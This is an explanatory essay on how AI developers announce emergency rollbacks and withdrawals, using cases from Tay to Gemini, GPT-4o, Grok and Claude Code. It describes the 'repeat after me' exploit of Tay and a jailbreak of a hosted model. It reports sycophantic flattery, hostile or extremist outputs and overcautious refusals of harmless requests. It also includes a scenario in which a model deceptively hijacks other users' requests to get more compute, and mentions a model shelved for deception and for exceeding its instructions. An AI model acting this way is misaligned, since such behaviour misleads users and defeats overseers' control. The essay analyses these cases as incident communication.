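# How AI developers should communicate emergency rollbacks and withdrawals of deployed models

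## What is an emergency rollback, and what has to be communicated?

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its Claude AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had received a US government order at 5:21 that afternoon barring all foreign nationals from both models, and it could comply only by disabling them for everyone.

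Strictly, an emergency rollback is the urgent replacement of a deployed model version or setting with an earlier one. People also use the term loosely for any urgent step a developer takes to change, limit or remove a model that people already rely on. The June 12 event was a withdrawal, because access to the two models ended altogether. An announcement of a withdrawal needs a different explanation from an announcement that an earlier version has been restored.

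### From a patched prompt to a withdrawn model

The steps a developer can take depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the file of numbers that training produced), so anyone can run a copy. The table orders the steps from mildest to strongest.

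| Step | What the developer does to a hosted model | What happens to published copies |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt patch | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Nothing; whoever runs a copy writes the instructions |
| Restriction | Keeps the model available but limits who may use it, how much or for what | Nothing outside the developer's own service |
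| Feature pause | Switches off one function and leaves the rest running | Nothing outside the developer's own service |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version or setting back in place | Nothing, unless the holder of a copy chooses to switch |
| Temporary withdrawal | Ends access and means to restore it | The download page disappears; the copies keep working |
| Permanent withdrawal | Ends access for good | The same |

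*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early account of this range, lists five kinds of measure. A developer can block particular users or serve only approved ones. It can limit how many prompts the model accepts per hour. It can weaken the model, for instance by shortening its context window (the amount of text it takes into account at once) or by filtering out answers that look like malware. It can forbid whole uses, such as self-driving cars. Finally, it can shut the model down, which may mean pulling it from the market, cutting power to the machines or destroying the files, possibly with a ban on relaunch until an independent reviewer approves.

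A developer can combine these steps. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the hourly prompt limit on its model, and journalists then discover that opposition forces are using agents built on it to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy firms. This is both a rollback of a setting and a restriction, but most users would notice only that their agents stop a few minutes into each hour.

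The toolkit has no separate row for returning to an older model version or for patching a system prompt. O'Brien and colleagues treat the older version mainly as a fallback for customers who cannot do without service. Their concern is catastrophe, and if nobody knows the cause of a problem, the older model may share the flaw, so they allow for withdrawing several versions together. The chipmaker NVIDIA does include rollback in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the passage, which provides for returning a model to a previous version or ending its availability if significant misuse risks emerge in production. Practice is less consistent than such documents suggest. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described incident response for AI as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and called for tested playbooks.

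The scale measures how much access users lose, which is a poor guide to how much disruption the loss causes. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anything depended on either by then. They feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once other products relied on them. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," but a government forced its withdrawal, so the case doesn't show whether a company would withdraw such a model voluntarily.

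### Once the weights are out

O'Brien and colleagues warn that their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. Microsoft's release of the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 showed why. Its researchers published the model's weights, then deleted them a few hours later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it elsewhere, so nobody could ever effectively remove it from the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

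Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the same fact as a reason for delaying his company's own open model: once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back," as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that release is irreversible, and adds that safeguards on open weights are relatively easy to remove. The developer therefore can't count on the protections it shipped. It can still warn people, publish a repaired version and ask them to switch, so intervening on an open-weight model consists almost entirely of the announcement.

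A developer can remove a model from one service while keeping it available through another. On October 31, 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn said that the model had fabricated news stories about her. VentureBeat reported Google's explanation that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Google kept the model available through the API. Lacsina notes in *Google AI model Gemma pulled after false rape claims against US Senator* that Gemma is also an open-weight family, so removing it from AI Studio did not affect copies that people already had. The word "pulled" was too strong because Google had restricted access to Gemma, and a reader who took the headline at face value would have thought the model was no longer available.

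Even when a model is hosted, its developer may not directly control all access to it. Amazon's cloud business also offers Claude to its customers, and its June 12 notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. A developer whose partners serve its model needs them to revoke access and give their customers the same explanation it gives its own.

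### Emergencies, retirements and outages

An intervention is an emergency when something has come to light about a model already in use and whoever decides has judged that waiting out an ordinary notice period would be worse than interrupting users. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of real responses to AI incidents, similarly separates disabling a system or feature after an incident from routine access rules and from withdrawal from a commercial market.

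In a planned retirement, the developer picks the date and can announce it well ahead. Users may still object. VentureBeat recalled that OpenAI announced the removal of popular older models from ChatGPT, then brought back one of them, GPT-4o, after users complained. No one loses access when a developer drops a model before release. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions.

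Outages are harder for users to tell apart from emergencies. On July 17, 2026, after Fable 5 had returned to service, users again could not select it. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) records a 71-minute outage, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to a mistaken demand for usage credits. The symptom was much the same as in June, when the government had ordered the model off. IsDown, a service that collects companies' status notices, lists the July billing fault as "Major" and the June withdrawal as "Minor". Whoever assigned the labels was using a scale built for technical faults, which had no good place for a deliberate removal.

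### The four messages

Users cannot tell from the symptom alone whether a fault or a deliberate decision caused it, so the developer has to tell them in its first message. A holding statement is a short first notice of what the developer knows, what it is doing and when it will provide more information. On June 12 Anthropic gave the time and substance of the order, named the two models, confirmed that its other models would keep running, admitted that the government's letter contained no specifics of the security concern, and promised more details within 24 hours. All of that belongs in a holding statement. Anthropic also included a long defence of Fable's safeguards, and put its apology and its promise to work on restoring access at the very end.

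Its status page gave much less information. The entry in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) consists of that headline and a link, and is stamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13. If that time is in UTC, the entry appeared about three and a half hours after the order arrived.

Developers then post updates while they work on the problem. During the suspension, an unrelated fault hit several Claude models. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that Anthropic marked the fault "investigating" at 14:19 UTC on June 23 and "identified" six minutes later. In a November 2026 outage, Anthropic listed which services had recovered, warned that scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that some had not run at all, and promised another update "soon". Customers can act on the information about late and skipped tasks, but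 "soon" is less useful to them. Status stages such as "investigating" and "identified" suit a fault that engineers are tracing, but they fit badly when the obstacle is a dispute with a government.

A postmortem is the later, detailed account of what failed, why the developer missed it and what will change. O'Brien and colleagues expressly ask that the review establish why the original threat modelling and risk management did not catch the problem.

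The final message is the restoration notice, which announces that access is returning and explains what the developer changed. After the July billing fault, one line was enough to announce that Fable 5 was available again without usage credits. A model withdrawn because it was dangerous needs a fuller notice, because users have to believe that the danger is gone. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company tests its repair and may have outsiders certify the results before it restores the model.

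Developers sometimes combine these messages or send them in a different order. In one post, which Android Authority reproduced, the WizardLM team apologised, named the test it had missed and said it was completing that test. It could do so because it knew at once that the cause was an overlooked item in the release process. Different readers also need different messages. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers contact safety-critical customers first and discuss replacements with them, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) also asks developers to check that their response plans contain what they need in order to communicate with downstream businesses.

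### Legitimacy and trust

These messages need to support both legitimacy and trust, which are easy to confuse. A decision is legitimate when the people it affects believe that the right party made it, by fair rules and for adequate reasons. Trust is the willingness to rely on the developer's competence and honesty without checking for oneself.

A customer who believed Anthropic's account of the June withdrawal would still trust the company but regard the withdrawal as illegitimate. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and it argued that the order to withdraw the model met none of those conditions. The alleged danger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and the company said other public models could find the same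 minor software flaws without one.

WizardLM 2 is the opposite case. Few people would dispute that Microsoft may take down its own model when its own rules required a test that nobody had run. The decision was legitimate, but the explanation also gave users a reason to doubt the competence of a team that had forgotten the test. Both readings are inferences from what the companies said in public, and a survey of users might have found more mixed views. They still suggest that admitting a mistake can support a decision while reducing trust in the developer, and that a developer should know whether it is trying to restore confidence in the decision or in itself.

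### Speaking before the cause is known

Users need to hear early, because until they do, they may keep relying on a faulty model or search for a bug in their own software. But the developer usually learns the cause late. O'Brien and colleagues work through an example. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of a model's answers stop matching the questions, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30 percent. The rate of unsatisfactory answers passes a 3 percent limit, which automatically cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader uses the authority given in the playbook to shut the model down, still without knowing the cause. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible for the hack and had been hijacking other users' requests to get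 more computing power.

At five that morning, the company could have issued a truthful holding statement reporting wrong answers, a shutdown and an investigation. If the statement had blamed outside attackers, the company would have had to retract that claim while asking people to believe its account of a model that deceives. In the scenario as written, the general notice to affected customers goes out only in the follow-up, after the tests, whereas in the other two scenarios customers hear during the response. The framework therefore leaves open how long a developer may wait to tell customers.

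Some details could also do harm. In the scenario with the outside certification, attackers have found prompts that defeat the company's filters faster than it can repair them, and regulators and rival developers meet to discuss whether other models are exposed too. A full public explanation with working examples would give those prompts to anyone who wanted to try them on the models still running. On June 12 Anthropic could describe the alleged jailbreak in a sentence (essentially, asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws) because the company thought the technique harmless. A developer that considers a technique dangerous has to omit that description or make it vague, just when its users most want to know what happened.

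## How did Microsoft, Meta and Google explain their early withdrawals?

In March 2016, Microsoft had to decide how to describe a harmful technique after Twitter users found a way to make its chatbot Tay post racist messages. It apologised and blamed attackers, but did not reveal what they had done. Meta in 2022, Microsoft again in 2023 and Google in 2024 handled similar failures differently. Such failures were already common by then, and Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 of them along with the companies' replies. But outsiders documented these four closely enough that the companies' statements can be checked against events.

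| Product | What went wrong | What the company did | First statement | Fuller explanation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Racist and abusive tweets, March 23, 2016 | Took the bot offline within 16 hours | March 24 | March 25 | By accident and briefly, March 30 |
| Galactica | Plausible but false scientific text, November 2022 | Removed the public demo, November 17 | November 17 | None at the time | None for the demo |
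| Bing's chatbot | Hostile replies, February 2023 | Capped the length of chats, February 17 | February 15 | February 17 | Looser caps, in steps |
| Gemini's images of people | Historically false images and odd refusals, February 2024 | Paused the feature, February 22 | February 21 | February 23 | Late August 2024, paying users first |

### Tay and the "coordinated attack"

Microsoft's chatbot Tay imitated a teenage American girl and was supposed to improve by talking to people. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended its account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Its parting tweet, preserved in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), was a joke about needing sleep after so many conversations. Someone who followed only the account could have thought the shutdown was part of the bot's persona.

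On Thursday, March 24, Microsoft gave reporters two different statements about Tay, neither of which included an apology. The first, apparently, was the one quoted by Fortune (2016), in which Microsoft conceded that "some of its responses are inappropriate" as the bot learns and said it was making adjustments. This badly understated the problem, since the bot had denied the Holocaust. In the other, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Within a day, Microsoft's explanation had shifted from the bot's learning process to abuse by its users.

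On Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for not having foreseen it. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. His statement was far better than either of Thursday's, but he accepted responsibility only for failing to predict an attack, which is a narrower admission than saying Microsoft had released a badly built product.

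The attack on Tay was coordinated to a degree. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from tweets and posts on the message board 4chan for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A 4chan thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day, and for almost six hours its readers baited the bot more or less at random, without much success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions and a working example on 4chan. The AI Incident Database also includes an account of a 4chan post that urged people to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

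People did organise, but they hardly needed to. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user failing to get an antisemitic remark from Tay, then getting one with the repeat command. Thomas thought that developers had written the command as a testing aid and never removed it. He later traced it to an old open-source chatbot library, and flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* endorses that argument. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. But if he was right, the fault lay in Microsoft's quality control, and the company could have found it without anticipating trolls.

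The repeat command probably does not account for every bad tweet. Thomas first believed that Tay learned phrases from users and reused them, but he retracted this the same afternoon because he could find no example. That evening he found a tweet that nobody had dictated, which linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler. Harvard's *Tay* lists poor filtering of what the bot learned as a separate weakness. Lee attributed the offensive tweets to a single exploited vulnerability. He seems to have been right about who provoked the bot, but his account does not seem to fully explain why the provocation worked.

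Lee did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld pointed out, although many people had already guessed. Security teams normally keep a flaw private until it is fixed, and Lee wrote that engineers were still working on this one. But Tay was offline, so nobody could use the trick on it, and the instructions had been on 4chan for two days. The secrecy therefore protected very little, unless Microsoft was worried about its other chatbots, such as XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users in China and which Lee mentioned only as a success. Without an explanation, readers could not tell whether Microsoft had a small bug to fix or a bot that could not safely learn from strangers.

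Opinions of Microsoft's apology differed. The commentator Hobson, who had worked out the flaw himself, admired the company's humility and openness. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph, quoted on Wikipedia, expected Microsoft to present Tay as a well-meant experiment and shift the discussion to the hatefulness of Twitter users.

On March 30, Tay came back online. Fortune (2016) reported that it tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, and also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Before Microsoft explained, people wondered whether hackers had taken over the account or the company was testing a fix, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's racist millennial chatbot made a brief and cryptic return to Twitter*. They had little information to judge by, because Lee had never identified the original flaw. The Independent's *TayTweets*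 quotes Microsoft's subsequent statement that it had activated the bot inadvertently during testing.

That explanation was quick, short and believable, but it came five days after Lee had promised to restore Tay only when Microsoft was confident it could control the bot. CNN's *Microsoft's racist teen bot briefly comes back to life, tweets about kush* (2016) judged that the problem did not appear to be fixed. Lee's promise covered only a deliberate relaunch, so the accidental one didn't break it, but it gave people another reason to doubt Microsoft's competence.

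### Galactica: a pause without a reason

Meta gave almost no explanation when it withdrew Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had tweeted on release day that it could write a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (reproduced in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*, 2022). Critics soon showed that its papers could be fluent nonsense. One reporter, cited in Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*, got it to write research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

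Meta removed the Galactica demo on November 17, two or three days after release, depending on the account. In its notice, printed in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Meta thanked people for trying Galactica and for their feedback, said the team had "paused the demo for now", and added that the models remained available to researchers. The notice included no reason, apology or condition for the demo's return.

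Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that LeCun gave his own reason in a tweet: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Anyone looking for Meta's view therefore found an official notice that thanked the critics and a senior employee who mocked them. Meta should have defended the model if LeCun was right and the alarm was false, but if the critics were right, it should have warned users about text they had already generated, which it did not do.

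The notice was also unclear about what Meta had withdrawn. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* interpreted it as limiting the models to researchers who asked for them. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the code was still available to anyone. So Meta had closed the website but left the model available, and one more sentence in the notice would have made that clear.

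### Bing: a cap on conversation

In February 2023 a second Microsoft chatbot misbehaved, and this time the company kept the product running. The new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, was open to a limited group of early users. Within days some of them were publishing alarming conversations. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) recounts an exchange from the Washington Post in which the bot told a user that it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that he or she was a journalist.

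Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published on February 15, covered the first week of testing. It opened by reporting that users had given a thumbs up to 71 percent of the answers they rated. Further down, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone." Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

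Two days later, Microsoft announced in another post that it was limiting everyone to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It repeated that very long chats confuse the model, and told users to click a broom icon to clear the conversation and start again. This was a good notice of a restriction because a user whose chat stopped after the fifth reply could find out why, what to do next, and that Microsoft might relax the limit later.

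Microsoft's reasons don't quite fit the limits, however. It had placed the trouble at 15 questions or more, yet it stopped conversations at 5 and did not explain the difference. It may have wanted a wide safety margin, which would have been easy to say. It also justified the limits partly by noting that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, but the limit of 50 applied to a whole day, not a single conversation. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The assurance that most users wouldn't run into the limits was literally true but rather soothing, given that about one in ten conversations had 15 messages or more.

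Microsoft's larger omission was the bot's hostility. The company did not describe the angry replies in either post, apologise to the people who had received them or tell users how to interpret them. Copying the user's tone could explain a rude answer to a rude question, but it is a poor explanation for a bot that claims to feel betrayed when someone mentions their job. By February 17 Microsoft had dropped the point about tone and mentioned only confusion, so a reader who had not seen the news would have thought that Bing just got confused in long chats.

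Microsoft also said that public testing had revealed the behaviour, and argued that a company could not learn this kind of thing in a laboratory alone. Yet early testers had already reported problems with the chatbot, which Microsoft had long called Sydney internally, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes signs that users in India had encountered similar behaviour in late 2022. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go slowly. Microsoft at first denied having tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on Bing users in India but later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*.

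None of this proves that whoever wrote the February posts knew about the earlier complaints, since a large company can lose a bug report. But a developer takes a risk by writing "we have found" before checking whether somebody reported the problem months earlier.

Microsoft soon raised the caps to 6 turns and 60 a day, and later to 10 and 120. Meanwhile, it was expanding the product. On February 22, the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) reported that the chatbot was coming to phones. Raising a limit in small, announced steps has an advantage over restoring full access at once, because the company can test each step and reverse it without much embarrassment. But without a public description of the hostile replies, users could not judge whether the steps were safe.

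### Gemini: two errors and a long pause

Google explained much more about the failure of Gemini's image generator. Users complained about the feature in February 2024, three weeks after its launch. Some had asked for historical figures and received images of a Black woman as a founding father of the United States, or of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Others found that Gemini refused to draw white people at all.

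Google partly defended Gemini in its first response, on Wednesday, February 21. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* quotes Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for the product, as saying that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world used Gemini, "but it's missing the mark here". He also admitted that some historical pictures were inaccurate. On Thursday the company paused Gemini's generation of all images of people and promised to "re-release an improved version soon", in a statement reported by Quartz. This was an adequate holding statement except for the word "soon", because Google could hardly have known yet how long the repair would take.

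On Friday, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave a fuller explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the team had tuned the feature to vary the people it drew, so that users who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would see a mix of ethnicities. The tuning made no exception for requests where variety was clearly wrong, such as a picture of a particular kind of person or a historical scene, which explains the Black Nazi soldiers. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

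Raghavan's post came one day after the pause and was specific. He explained the purpose of the tuning, distinguished two faults that the public had treated as one, and said the feature was separate from Search and from Google's underlying models. He apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) described him as plainly admitting the fault, and BusinessWorld (2024) called his post candid and transparent.

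Other readers were much less impressed. The Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* described the post as a "partial explanation" and noted that Raghavan had mentioned none of the offending images. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called it "highly disingenuous", mainly because Raghavan did not explain how Google could have missed behaviour that turned up in ordinary requests. TRPlane's *Google admits it lost control of image-generating AI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, objected to his claim that the model had "become" too cautious, pointing out that Google had built the model.

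That objection is fair. Raghavan used "we" for the good intentions and "the model" for the excess. Companies may have a reason to write this way, since *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) proposed that consumers react less harshly to an algorithm's error than to a person's. Users had also discovered that Gemini was adding words to their requests before drawing. If they asked for a person holding a sign, the added words sometimes appeared on the sign. Someone at Google had decided on those additions, but Raghavan used the general term "tuning", which did not reveal them.

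Supporters and critics of the post were mostly judging different parts of it. Raghavan was candid about what went wrong in the pictures but didn't say why Google had released the feature in that state, which a postmortem should explain. A company may not have the answer after one day, but Raghavan could have said so and given a date for providing it.

Raghavan ended the apology by warning that he could not promise Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that he was disappointed by this, given Google's resources and its record in search. The warning was honest and better than a promise of perfection, but Raghavan did not say how much less often the fault would occur, which readers of an apology want to know.

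Chief executive Sundar Pichai was blunter in a memo to Google staff the following Tuesday, which Albergotti (2024) published in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias", a word Raghavan had avoided. He included text answers as well as images. Gemini had, for example, declined to rank Elon Musk's influence on society above or below Hitler's. The changes he planned included improved launch processes and tougher testing, which amounts to admitting that the old ones had been inadequate. Albergotti took a milder view than most critics, writing that nobody at Google had set out to produce such pictures and that the company had botched an attempt to reduce bias.

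A few days later Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter. He said the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported. He also estimated that Gemini was at least 80 percent better on the test cases Google had covered, a kind of figure that Raghavan's post did not include. In less than two weeks the public heard that the feature was generally a good thing, that it had two tuning errors, that it had shown bias and that Google had not tested it properly. These accounts are compatible, but the most useful admissions came from a leaked memo and an informal remark, so someone who had read only the official post would have missed them.

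Shares in Google's parent company Alphabet fell 5.4 percent from the Thursday of the pause to the middle of the next week, a loss of about $96.9 billion in market value, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 0.6 percent, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, using an earlier five-day window, put the fall at only 1.5 percent and called it minor. A general market slump is an unlikely cause, since the Nasdaq fell much less than Alphabet. But these figures can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the images, the text answers or unrelated news about Alphabet, or show whether Raghavan's explanation made things better or worse. They also don't show whether people stopped using Gemini or trusted it less.

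On February 26 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024), but it took six months. A long pause is defensible when the repair is hard, and waiting was better than restoring a feature that still failed. Giving a forecast was a mistake because it made the time spent on careful work look like a missed deadline.

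Google's notice that it was restoring images of people took up a few paragraphs near the end of a product announcement, *New in Gemini*. Paying subscribers would get the feature first, in English, with a newer image model. Google mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and clear product principles. It also listed what the tool would still not generate, including identifiable real people and children. Google did not mention the pause, the two tuning errors or the review that Pichai had promised in February, so readers could not tell whether any of the changes addressed the original faults. Some subscribers could not yet use the feature. When CBS News asked for a picture of a person that Thursday, Gemini replied that image generation of people was "coming soon".

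## What makes a technical explanation convincing?

When Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, it identified two faults but did not explain why it had released the feature in that state. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have since published more technical accounts of faults in products already in use. Readers can compare these accounts by asking whether the developer named a specific cause, explained why it had missed the fault, gave an account that outsiders could check, and kept the promises that came with it.

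Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, suggested a similar standard in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), saying developers should explain what changed, when, whom it affected and what they are doing to prevent a repeat. A company could meet that standard with a false account or with promises it later dropped, so it also matters whether anyone can check that the account is true and the promises are kept.

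### What went wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of an honest answer. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) highlighted a user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the title of the user's Reddit post, recommended investing $30,000.

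OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they patched the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot Grok replies to people who tag it on the social network X. For several hours on May 14, 2025, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts, many of those people got irrelevant remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One person who asked about a picture of a dog received a long reply about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In July Grok praised Hitler and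 called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI switched it off on X while leaving its other services running.

In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Fault | Start | End | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | April 24–25, 2025 | April 28–29 | May 2 |
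| Grok's remarks about South Africa | May 14, 2025 | Within hours | By May 16 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8 | July 11 |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | April 23 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | April 23 |
| Claude Code's word limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | April 23 |

### Naming the cause

OpenAI explained itself twice, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of April 29. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Readers could not tell from this what the feedback was or how it had changed the model. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

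OpenAI answered both questions in its long post of May 2. It trains its ChatGPT updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one, so the new reward probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

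Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data score the flattering answer two points higher. If both count equally, the flattering answer scores one point higher overall, even though the main signal hasn't changed. OpenAI did not publish the real weights. It called its account an early assessment and said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

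The two posts aren't entirely consistent. On April 29 OpenAI described thumbs-up data as a normal part of training its models, but on May 2 it presented the reward based on that data as an addition in this update. Both can be true if it had previously used the data in another way. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, but he was delighted with the longer May 2 post and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

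Anthropic was the most specific of the three companies. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave the date, purpose and effect of each change. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks before acting, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer.

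The March 26 fault was a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, and wrote code to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made the earlier edits. Each deletion also made the system reprocess text it could otherwise have taken from a cache (a temporary store), which Anthropic believed was why users were hitting their usage limits early. An explanation is easier to believe when one cause accounts for two complaints that had seemed unrelated.

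xAI's explanation in May was much thinner. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt that had bypassed the company's review process, but did not say who had made the change or why. It had given a similar explanation in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blaming that change on a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet."

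In July xAI gave far more detail. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its apology, and *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated code upstream of the bot, meaning code that runs before a request reaches the model, and accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI tested the instructions separately and found three lines that together led Grok to echo extremist posts. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

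xAI named a specific cause, old instructions still in its code, but didn't explain where they had come from or why they were still there. It also said it had disabled Grok "due to increased abusive usage", which partly blamed users, much as Microsoft had done with Tay. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references had come without any prompting.

Some people doubted that a few lines of text could have done so much. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison (2025), argued that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism by adjusting a system prompt. If he was right, Grok had weak safeguards and the prompt merely exposed them. xAI had said the cause was independent of the underlying model, so it did not address this possibility.

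### Why nobody caught it

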